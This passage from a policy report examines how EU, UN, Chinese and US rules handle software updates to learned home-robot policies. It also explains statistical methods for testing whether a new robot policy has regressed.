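China has its own mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024. It has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and covers mostly the same topics as No. 156, including the maker's management system and safe installation.

Chinese makers must also file their updates with the government before sending them. Under rules that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's equipment centre issued in April 2022, a maker files information on its ability to manage updates, on each vehicle model and its updatable functions, and on each update. If an update does not change the vehicle's performance in safety, energy use, emissions or theft protection, the maker can send it right after filing. If it does, the maker must also submit evidence that the vehicle still meets the rules. An update to automated driving functions at level 3 or above,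 where the car drives itself under some conditions, needs the ministry's approval.

The filing gives the authority a list of all updates, whereas under No. 156 it may have to find some by sampling. The Chinese rules also base the amount of scrutiny on an update's effect, which suits robots better than a rule based on the number of changed files. But the maker is usually the first to judge that effect. A maker that believed its faster policy was no less safe could file the update in the lightest category and send it the same day.

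### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted its first regulation for fully self-driving vehicles, to be numbered 185. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect within about a month. However, the UN's official notification (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries without type approval, such as the United States, which would have to turn it into national rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comments on the draft.

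The drafters faced a problem similar to the one home robots pose. No list of test manoeuvres can represent everything that happens on a road. The regulation therefore relies more on the maker's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Japan's representative explained this to the forum in March, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

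A safety management system is how a company organises its safety work: who is responsible, how staff identify and reduce risks, how the company trains them, and how warnings reach the people who can act on them. An auditor examines this system as well as the finished car. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The maker must show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to Connected Automated Driving, the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

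A safety case for a home robot might start from the claim that the robot can clear a table with people seated at it. For that to be true, the robot would have to detect a hand within reach of its arm, stop in time, and never carry hot liquid over a person. Each of these supporting claims would need test results behind it. When the policy changes, this structure shows which claims rest on tests of the old weights. The claim about stopping may partly still hold, since stopping also depends on the brakes and motor control. The claim about hot liquid would need retesting if the policy alone keeps the cup away from people.

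The new regulation addresses some changes after approval. It and two earlier regulations on driving automation let a maker apply for a new approval to separate the software of cars already registered from that of new cars, for example when the rules or the hardware change. Authorities are to avoid repeating tests where they can, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In November 2025 the United Kingdom proposed deleting a paragraph on validating software updates from an earlier draft as a leftover, because the drafting group had already agreed on proposals for cyber security and software updates (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025)).

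Regulators have not fully settled when an update needs a fresh assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the work programme for the regulation's second phase includes "system updates and thresholds" and, as a separate item, automated driving based on end-to-end AI. An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions, much as a robot's learned policy does. Japan has pointed out that it is hard to see how such models reach their decisions, and hard to reproduce a fault or find its cause. The group responsible for the second phase holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

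One proposal before the forum, made by the Netherlands in October 2026, would let companies with an audited AI management system release model updates without having them approved again. The system would cover training data, model development, validation, change control and monitoring. This would suit a product that changes every week, since no authority could retest it that often. But a well-run company can still release a bad policy, and nobody outside the company would have looked at that policy before it reached the public.

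### The record for a faster table-clearing policy

Suppose a regulation modelled on No. 156 applied to home robots, and an authority had approved the robot's arm with fixed limits on speed and force. The maker of the 10,000 robots now wants to send its faster policy and fills in the nine fields:

| Field | Entry for the update |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Clear tables faster |
| Systems or functions it may affect | Every chore, since all of them use the same weights |
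| Which of these have approval | The arm |
| Effect on other requirements for approved systems | None found |
| Effect on approval parameters | None: the speed and force limits are unchanged |
| Whether the maker sought approval for the update | No |
| How and when the robot can install it | On the charger, with an empty gripper and enough battery |
| Confirmation of safe installation | Yes: the robot checks the sender and the checksum |
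| Confirmation of verification and validation | Yes: faster in trials, with no more dropped plates |

Every entry could be accurate and still not show whether the arm now swings closer to a person at the table. The second field is the most useful because a maker that has to write "every chore" must admit that an update meant for tables could also change how the robot folds laundry or opens a door. An auditor can then ask what the maker tested besides tables.

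The fourth and fifth fields depend heavily on interpretation. The maker found the approved limits unchanged and saw no reason to notify the authority. An auditor could reply that the authority had tested the arm with the old weights, so its results no longer covered the robot. Both readings cause problems. New weights would almost never need approval under the maker's reading, however differently the robot behaved. If every change of weights needed approval, as the auditor's reading implies, a company that updates its robots weekly, as Weave does, would have to ask about 50 times a year.

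### What a version number cannot show

A version number and a checksum together give good evidence of which weights a robot is running. This identifies the robots to recall and lets an investigator load the same weights to try to reproduce an accident.

A checksum does not show how the robot behaves, or even how large a change is. If a maker alters one weight out of 300 million by a tiny amount, the checksum will differ as completely as after months of retraining, although the robot might move exactly as before. The same weights can also produce different behaviour. In designs whose action expert starts from random noise, the same robot can move differently on two attempts at the same table, and the differences between homes are much larger.

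Under the RXSWIN rule, the number can stay the same if the maker in the example is right that the update does not affect the approval. An inspector would then find the same RXSWIN on robots with the old and new policies, even though one moves noticeably faster. Home robots should therefore carry a number that changes with every release of weights, and the maker's register should list test results for each number by task. The inspector could then look up how each version performed in tests near people, with glassware and on chores that the update was not meant to change. The register would still cover behaviour only in the situations the maker had tested.

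### When a worse policy installs correctly

Clause 7.2.2.1.1, on restoring the previous version, applies only if an update fails or is interrupted. Suppose the robots download the faster policy overnight, check it, install it and report success. At breakfast, one of them knocks a cup of coffee over a child. Because the update installed successfully, the clause does not require the maker to restore the previous version, or even to have kept it on the robot.

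The rest of the text suggests that an update "fails" when its installation fails, rather than when the new software makes the product worse. The next clause requires enough power to complete the update process, including a possible restoration, which makes sense only if restoration is part of the installation. Right after an update runs, the maker must also tell the user whether it succeeded, and at that point nobody can know how the new software behaves in use. Even after a failed installation, the maker does not have to restore the old version if the vehicle enters a safe state.

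A defender of the regulation can reply that it deals with bad behaviour before release. The maker must confirm that every update passed verification and validation. To get its certificate, the maker must also show that its methods for checking the software's functions and code are appropriate. An authority that found a maker releasing poorly tested updates could withdraw the certificate. If a new policy drops twice as many glasses as the old one, any serious validation would reveal it, and the maker could not honestly confirm that the update had passed.

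This reply is right about faults frequent enough to appear in tests, but it does not help with rare ones. The fault that occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours would appear somewhere in the fleet every two and a half days, yet it has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000 robot-hours. The duty to validate ends when the update is released, and the maker needs a way to return to the old policy after that.

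The regulation also leaves the maker and its auditor to decide what counts as "appropriate" validation. This is a smaller gap for cars, because other UN regulations set technical requirements for each approved system. Makers can validate new steering software against Regulation No. 79, for instance. No equivalent regulation sets out how a home robot's arm should move around a seated child. Until one exists, an update would pass validation if it met whatever standard its maker had chosen, which in the example was speed and the number of dropped plates.

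## Which updates should need a new safety assessment

The maker of the 10,000 robots could send its faster policy, and every later update, to an independent assessor before release. If each assessment took six weeks, a maker that updates weekly would have several newer versions waiting by the time the first one came back. It would soon give up on small improvements, including those that make the robot safer. Alternatively, it could have the robot assessed only once, before sale. After a year of weekly updates, little of that assessment would still apply except the parts about the hardware.

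Product law usually lets makers release small changes on their own responsibility but requires a new assessment for large ones. In vehicle approval, the test is whether a change affects what the authority approved. In EU product law, it is whether the change is a "substantial modification", which two EU laws define differently.

### The test in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some guides still give 14 January, which was the date before an official correction listed by IBF Solutions, a compliance software company. Before selling a machine, the maker must show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Makers assess most machines themselves, but for some machines they must involve a notified body,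 an independent organisation that a government has designated for this work.

Under Article 3(16), a later change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It alters the machine by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
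- That hazard or risk requires new protection. This means either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Whoever carries out such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must do a new conformity assessment. Private users who modify their own machine for their own use are exempt.

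A software update is clearly a digital change, but the other conditions fit a maker's own updates badly. A maker that trains and ships a new policy has planned it in the ordinary sense, and if that were enough, no update from the maker could ever be substantial. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) suggest a stricter reading. Under them, the original risk assessment should address software updates that the maker foresees when the machine goes on the market. On this reading, an update would be exempt only if the maker had considered it at that time, but the definition itself sets no such deadline.

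The condition about new protection is even harder to apply to learned behaviour. Suppose a new policy swings the arm closer to people. If the maker has to add a sensor that stops the arm and change the safety controls to use it, the update is a substantial modification. If the maker thinks more training will solve the problem, or if no sensor would help, the update may not be a substantial modification, even though the risk to people is the same.

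The regulation does apply to the new policy in robots sold after the update, which contain the new weights. These robots must meet the safety requirements when they go on sale, and the maker has to take account of design changes during series production. The 10,001st robot therefore needs an assessment that covers the new policy, but the 10,000 already in homes can receive the same policy without one unless it is a substantial modification.

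### Machines whose behaviour evolves

The regulation is stricter when a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. The maker must then involve a notified body, though only for that part of the machine. A safety function protects people, for example by stopping the arm when a hand comes near, so a network that only folds shirts does not perform one.

Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Their software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. No machine may change its own settings or rules while learning if the change could be dangerous. The maker's original risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

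The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving", and thinks the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. A robot that adjusts its own weights at home clearly qualifies. A policy that stays frozen between releases does not evolve by itself, but if the maker retrains it every week on the fleet's recordings, it may change just as much over a year. An official guide could settle what the term covers, though it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, four chapters were out by November 2026, but the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions.

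### The test in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, whether an update needs a new assessment depends partly on what the first one covered. The Act's current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. Those requirements include risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The intended purpose includes the uses the provider describes in its advertising, as well as in its instructions and technical documents.

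This test suits learned policies better than the machinery test. It ties foresight to a particular assessment, so a maker cannot decide afterwards that it had planned the update. It also applies whether or not the robot needs a new guard.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. A general promise that the robot will gain abilities with every update would hardly meet that standard.

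### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and most of them will never apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a high-risk system is on the market by then, the provider can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not specify whether new weights count as such a change.

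The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 43 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. These acts are to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of provisions they must reflect: the technical requirements for high-risk systems, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

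Article 43 is missing from that list too. The duty to document planned changes is one of the technical requirements, so it may carry over to machinery without the Article 43 exception that makes such planning worthwhile. The French organisation EUROGIP notes that the legislator's stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, and that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. Unless the Commission adds a rule on planned changes, which it still could, a robot that counts as machinery will face only the Machinery Regulation's own test for updates.

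### Which home robots fall under which law

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A washing machine with Wi-Fi is one example in the recitals. The regulation does not state whether a laundry-folding robot is also a household appliance. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) assumes that the regulation covers consumer robots, including domestic cleaning devices. This assumption is safest for a humanoid that its maker also offers to hotels or care homes, because that robot isn't intended only for domestic use. It is less safe for a stationary laundry folder, which looks much more like an appliance.

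AI in a product is high-risk under the Act only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. In their example, AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. The draft appeared on 19 May and creates no new obligations, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026). It predates the Omnibus, which kept both routes to being a safety component.

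A table-clearing policy is for convenience, but it would probably be a safety component because its failure could scald a child. It may still not be high-risk. The Machinery Regulation always requires third-party assessment for a short list of products, and the only entries likely to fit a home robot are self-evolving systems that ensure a safety function. A maker can instead use conventional software to detect people and stop the arm. A second list includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. The maker can assess these itself only if it follows recognised standards or specifications that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing AI built into regulated products such as machinery as automatically high-risk.

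| Home robot | Main product law | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk under the AI Act? | Test for later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household appliance with Wi-Fi | Radio equipment directive | Usually the maker | Probably not | General EU guidance on changed products |
| Machinery with conventional safety functions | Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker | Probably not | Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation |
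| Machinery in which self-evolving AI ensures a safety function | Machinery Regulation | A notified body, for the AI part | Probably | The same, plus the delegated acts due by August 2028 |

For household appliances, the Commission's non-binding Blue Guide treats a changed product as new if, among other things, its purpose or performance has changed in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee and the risk has risen. This test is close to the right one for home robots because it doesn't depend on whether the maker adds a guard.

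These rules give makers a reason to keep safety functions in conventional code, which is probably good for safety because engineers can inspect it. But the rules don't require anyone outside the company to check the policy, and some dangers, such as a robot holding hot tea over a child, depend on the policy alone.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI have the same problem with updates, and US law offers them a way around it. A maker normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a device, and again for any later change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, the law has let the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the maker can make the planned changes without another application, provided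 it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It explains whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every device will receive the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
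- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on X-rays and wants to retrain it for another brand of scanner. Its plan would name the kind of scanner, the source of the new images and the share of known tumours that the new version must find. If the new version misses that target, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to diagnose fractures as well, it needs a new application, because changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use.

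### A plan for a table-clearing robot

A plan for the faster policy might let the maker raise the arm's usual speed near a table from 0.5 to at most 0.8 metres per second. Rooms, objects, force limits and the kinds of people nearby would stay the same. The protocol would state which homes supply training data, which parts of the network stay frozen, and how the robot must perform with people seated at the table. Because all chores share the same weights, the protocol would also need to set a minimum result for laundry and doors as well as plates. The impact assessment would have to cover the faster arm's longer stopping distance.

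Such a plan would be harder to carry out for home robots than for X-ray software. The X-ray company can run every new version on the same stored images at little cost. A robot's movements change what its cameras see next, so old recordings show only what followed the old policy's movements. To test each version, the maker would need new physical trials or a good simulator.

Someone would also need to approve the plan. No US agency approves home robots before sale. In the EU, a notified body could review the plan for a robot whose learned system ensures a safety function, but makers of other robots would be approving their own plans. A self-approved plan still has some value if the maker has to file it before training the new version, because an investigator can later compare the tests the maker promised with the tests it ran.

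### The missing limits in ISO 13482

A plan needs figures for what counts as safe enough, but the current revision of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. It does address how makers identify hazards and assess risks in different situations of use. The revision updates the 2014 edition and extends it to service robots more generally. It was moving into final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026).

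Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers this a serious gap. Lee argues that safety in a home depends on the robot and the people together, because each affects what the other does next. The standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but has no binding criteria for them. Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal when a committee sets a limit, and notes that the working groups do not systematically include older people, who are often the intended users.

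A single limit for every home might be wrong, since a speed that is safe around a healthy adult may not be safe around someone who uses a walking frame. That is a good reason to leave some judgement to the maker's risk assessment, but it does not explain the lack of test methods. A standard could describe how to measure the closest distance between a moving arm and a seated person, and let the acceptable distance depend on who lives in the home. This would at least make results comparable between makers and between versions of the same policy.

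The gap also matters legally. Under the Machinery Regulation, a product that follows a standard listed for that purpose in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the EU lists a standard without limits, a maker could gain that presumption largely by following the right procedure.

### Three updates

| Update | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's definition | Advance plan | Suggested check |
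|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster table clearing | Substantial only if unforeseen and in need of new protection | Substantial if unforeseen and it affects compliance | Can cover it | Retest people near the arm and all other chores |
| Carrying hot drinks | Substantial only if unforeseen and in need of new protection | Substantial unless the first assessment covered it | Should not cover it | New assessment |
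| Security patch, same weights | Not substantial | Not substantial | Not needed | Short test of outputs and timing |

The faster policy does the same job in the same places, so much of the original assessment still holds, including the parts on the battery, the motors and the fixed force limit. The maker should redo the parts that rely on how the old policy moved. It could do this itself if it has a plan that an outside body has approved. Otherwise, an independent assessor should review the new results, because the maker has a commercial reason to find the extra speed harmless.

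Carrying hot drinks introduces a new hazard. It changes the robot's intended purpose under the AI Act's definition. Under the Machinery Regulation, whether the update is substantial could depend on how the maker addresses the hazard. Adding a temperature sensor connected to the safety controls would make it substantial, whereas training the robot to hold cups level might not, even if the sensor protected people better. If the old policy can already carry a full cup, the maker might only need to remove a line that forbids it, without changing the weights. A rule that required reassessment only when the weights change would then miss the most dangerous of the three updates.

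The security patch should go out quickly, since a delay leaves every robot open to attack. It still needs a brief check. The maker can feed recorded camera images to the old and new software with the same starting noise, and the unchanged policy should produce the same movements. The maker should also measure how quickly the robot reacts. If the patch makes it react 0.05 seconds later, an arm moving at 0.8 metres per second travels another 4 centimetres before it starts to brake. If the patch fails either test, the maker should treat it as a behavioural update.

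### Many small updates

A maker could also reach the faster policy gradually. If each weekly release raised the arm's usual speed by 1%, it would rise from 0.5 to about 0.82 metres per second after 50 releases. Each release would look minor, but together they would change the robot as much as the single large update.

The Machinery Regulation's definition handles successive updates badly. It refers to "a modification" that increases "an existing risk", but doesn't specify whether that is the risk at the time of sale or the risk just before the latest update. If it is the latter, the maker compares each version only with the one before it. The AI Act's definition uses the initial assessment as a fixed starting point, but it too describes a single change.

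Testing each version against its predecessor also makes drift hard to detect. Suppose a robot drops one glass in every 1,000 table clearings, and each weekly update raises that rate by 2%. After 50 updates it drops 2.7 glasses per 1,000. The maker would need about 40 million clearings with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a single 2% increase at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need only about 10,000 clearings with the original version and 10,000 with the latest to have the same chance of detecting the whole year's change.

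The maker should compare every candidate with both the last version that had a full assessment and the version in service. Comparing it only with the assessed version would miss some regressions. If updates had halved the number of dropped glasses since the assessment, a release that doubled the current number could still pass. The maker should report results separately for each chore and for people near the robot.

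A new assessment should follow when the total change exceeds a limit set in advance, such as the 0.8 metres per second in the example plan, or after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if no measured limit has been reached. The fixed period is needed because the maker can measure only the changes it has thought of, and it may miss changes in how the household behaves. If Lee is right that people and robots shape each other's behaviour, a family that has watched the robot clear the table safely for months may start to sit closer to it and let a toddler play beside it. The original assessment may have assumed people would keep their distance.

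## Testing a new policy in physical trials

Before the maker of the 10,000 robots releases the faster policy, it has to find out whether that policy is at least as good as the one in service. At some point the robots have to clear real tables, and for each trial someone has to lay the table, record the result and reset the room. The outcomes are also noisy. The same policy can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next, so a worse policy can look better after a few lucky trials.

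### How many trials a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of trials n that each policy needs:

n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two policies' true success rates. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test has a 5% chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

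Detecting an improvement from a 90% success rate to 92% takes about 3,200 trials of each policy, while detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 of each. At ten minutes per trial, the first comparison would take ten robots about 107 hours each, and the second less than seven. A maker that releases updates every week can therefore use physical trials to catch large regressions, but rarely to confirm small improvements.

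Robotics teams usually run between 10 and 60 trials per setting (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*). *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that a measured success rate near 90% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way with 10 trials, and by about 6 with 100.

A team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 physical trials per task and policy, according to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Even with 50 trials per policy, a maker would miss a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% about seven times in ten, though it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 68%. The rest of the protocol is easier to recommend. The people running the trials don't know which policy is on the robot, and the policies take turns in random order from the same starting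 positions. This keeps the staff's hopes, changes in light and gripper wear from biasing the comparison.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes trials when one policy is clearly better. Sequential tests let testers check the results repeatedly and stop early, because they account for the repeated checks in advance. If testers instead check an ordinary test at the 5% level after every trial and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, the false alarm rate rises far above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

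Snyder and colleagues developed a test called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. The maker first chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials, say 5% and 500 per policy. The trials then run in pairs, one with the old policy and one with the new. The maker tracks three counts: the pairs so far, the old policy's successes and the new policy's successes. The maker looks these up in a precomputed table to see whether to stop and declare a winner or to continue.

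An algorithm builds the table by calculating how likely each combination of counts would be if both policies were equally good, in which case declaring a winner would be a mistake. It marks as many combinations as possible as stopping points while keeping the total risk of such a mistake within a limit. The limit rises by the same amount with each pair, 0.01 percentage points in this example. If the test reaches the maximum number of pairs without hitting a stopping point, it ends undecided.

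| Comparison | Success rates | Trials available per policy | Trials per policy before STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, earlier and later version of a policy | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
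| Spoon on a towel, simulated | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Aubergine in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The first two rows show ranges because the team repeated the analysis with different maximums. On the three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy instead of 1,500, while two older sequential methods needed 554 and 578. The carrot trials show STEP's limits, as the team estimates that a reliable decision there would require allowing up to about 500 trials per policy if the observed rates were the true ones.

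To pass a promotion gate, a maker should have to show that the new policy is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. A rule that blocks an update only if a test proves it worse would reward makers for testing very little, because updates would pass after inconclusive tests, which do not show that the two policies are equally good. If both policies succeed 90% of the time, ruling out a loss of ten percentage points takes about 140 trials of each, and ruling out a loss of five points takes about 570.

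### Grading the trials

A robot that clears nine plates and drops the tenth fails, and so does one that never moves. Counting both simply as failures wastes information. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X of 1 and updates it after each pair of trials:

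Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · [1 + ξ · (r_new − r_old)]

The two r values are the policies' scores in that pair. The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the scores affect the evidence, and the method adjusts it using earlier pairs only. If ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by 20% with each pair in which the new policy scores 0.9 and the old one 0.5.

For a 5% error rate, the maker stops the test and concludes that the new policy is better once X reaches 1/0.05, or 20. In the example this takes 17 pairs. If the new policy is no better, X does not tend to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the maker checks. To test for a regression, the maker swaps the two scores.

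The team applied STEP and N-SCORE to existing results from five physical tasks, with 50 trials per task for each of two policies. The fixed design used 500 trials, while STEP would have needed 376 and N-SCORE 286. For clearing a counter, STEP needed 23 pairs of trials and N-SCORE 16. For cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, STEP reached no decision within 50 pairs, but N-SCORE did after 29 and 36. On five simulated tasks, the totals were 2,000 trials for the fixed design, 1,280 for STEP and 598 for N-SCORE. Most of the saving comes from the graded scores rather than the new formula, since an older method that used the same scores needed only 260 physical trials.

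Grading requires someone to decide how much each step is worth. If dropping a glass loses one point out of eight, a policy that works more thoroughly but breaks more glasses could score higher than a more careful one.

Both methods also assume that trials are independent. Trials in a home often aren't, because a robot that loads the dishwasher badly makes its next job harder. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of robot jobs, recommends counting whole runs rather than individual jobs when estimating uncertainty, or correcting for the dependence between jobs. If a robot does several chores in an evening, its maker should treat the evening as one trial unless someone resets the kitchen between chores.

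### Regressions hidden by the average

Suppose a robot succeeds at each of ten tasks 80% of the time. After an update, its success rate rises to 85% on nine tasks and falls to 50% on the tenth. The average rises to 81.5%. If the tenth task is carrying glasses, the household has a worse robot even though the maker's headline figure has improved.

Testing every task separately solves this but makes false alarms more likely. If a maker tests 50 tasks and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an update that changes nothing still has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of triggering at least one. A gate that rejected every update with an alarm would reject almost all of them, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

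The usual correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level among the tests, leaving 0.1% for each of 50 tasks. Detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% then takes about 430 trials per policy on each task instead of 200. Testing all 50 tasks would take more than 21,000 trials per policy, which no maker could run every week.

The maker can run fewer trials by testing every task at the 5% level and repeating the test, with fresh trials, only for tasks that raise an alarm. If the update changes nothing, two or three tasks will raise a false alarm, and the chance that any of them does so twice is about 12%. But a real regression must also show up twice. With 80% power in each round, the maker would detect it only 64% of the time, so the first round needs more trials than the basic formula suggests. For tasks that involve knives, hot liquids or people, one alarm should be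 enough to hold the update until engineers have investigated, because a missed regression would reach 10,000 homes, while a false alarm delays the release by only some days.

### How often policies forget

The amount of this testing needed depends on how often training on one task worsens performance on another. Three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions. All used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

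In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) continued to train SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million weights, on seven tasks at once. The policy learned by trial and error, with random noise added to its movements so that it would try new ones. A task counted as collapsed if its success rate fell below half its starting value. With a fixed amount of noise, tasks collapsed in two of three training runs. When a network learned how much noise to add, four to six of the seven tasks collapsed in every run. When a controller added more noise in unfamiliar or difficult situations, no tasks collapsed.

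The paper's results only weakly support its warning that tasks can collapse while average success still looks acceptable. In all five runs with a collapse, average success also fell, from 65% to 47% or less, so a gate that checked only the average would have stopped them. No method improved on the starting policy. With three runs per method, the difference between fixed noise and the controller could be due to chance.

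In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested the larger policy π0-FAST on ten tasks. They collected new demonstrations for the five tasks it did worst, starting from moments when it seemed likely to need help. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 59.8% of trials. After training on the new demonstrations alone, at the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, the best version succeeded in 28.4%. It succeeded in 56.4% of trials on the five tasks without new demonstrations, and almost never on the five with them. Mixing the old training data back in, a practice called replay, raised overall success to 72.4%, and success on the five tasks without new demonstrations to 95.6%. A much lower learning rate also prevented most of the forgetting, even without the old data, but the policy learned less. It succeeded in 62.8% of trials overall and 34.4%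 on the five tasks with new demonstrations, compared with 49.2% on those five with replay. A maker that trains only on corrections for its robots' worst failures, at the usual learning rate, could easily make its robots worse.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more encouraging. In its experiments, two large pretrained policies, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, and smaller ones trained from scratch learned tasks one after another. The training replayed a sample of the data from earlier tasks. With a 20% sample, Pi0 improved slightly on earlier tasks on average, GR00T lost about 3 percentage points, and the small policies lost 13 to 25. With a 2% sample, the large policies lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

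Without any replay, the large policies also forgot heavily. On one group of tasks, success at earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 points for Pi0 and 75 for GR00T. Pi0 had not lost the skills entirely, since it recovered its peak performance with 6% to 11% of the original training steps. This makes the policy easier for an engineer to repair, but it doesn't prevent accidents in the home before the repair, such as a dropped glass.

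The last two studies both found that ordinary training without old data causes severe forgetting, and that enough old data prevents most of it. SmolVLA's collapses are harder to explain this way, because it trained on all seven tasks throughout. Replaying old data therefore lowers the risk, but old tasks still need testing. An average loss near zero can also include a gain on one task and a loss on another. A maker should record how much old data it replayed for each task, and test most heavily the tasks with the least.

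### Robots and homes that supplied no training data

A policy may do well on the robots and tables that produced its training data and badly elsewhere. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) addressed the robot part of this problem. Up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots collected experience for a shared policy, but all tests used two other G2s that had contributed none. Each test robot ran 60 trials per task without human help.

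The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding T-shirts, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials. On phone packing, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, and each of the two test robots succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. With 120 trials in total, the true rate probably lies between 94% and 99.5%.

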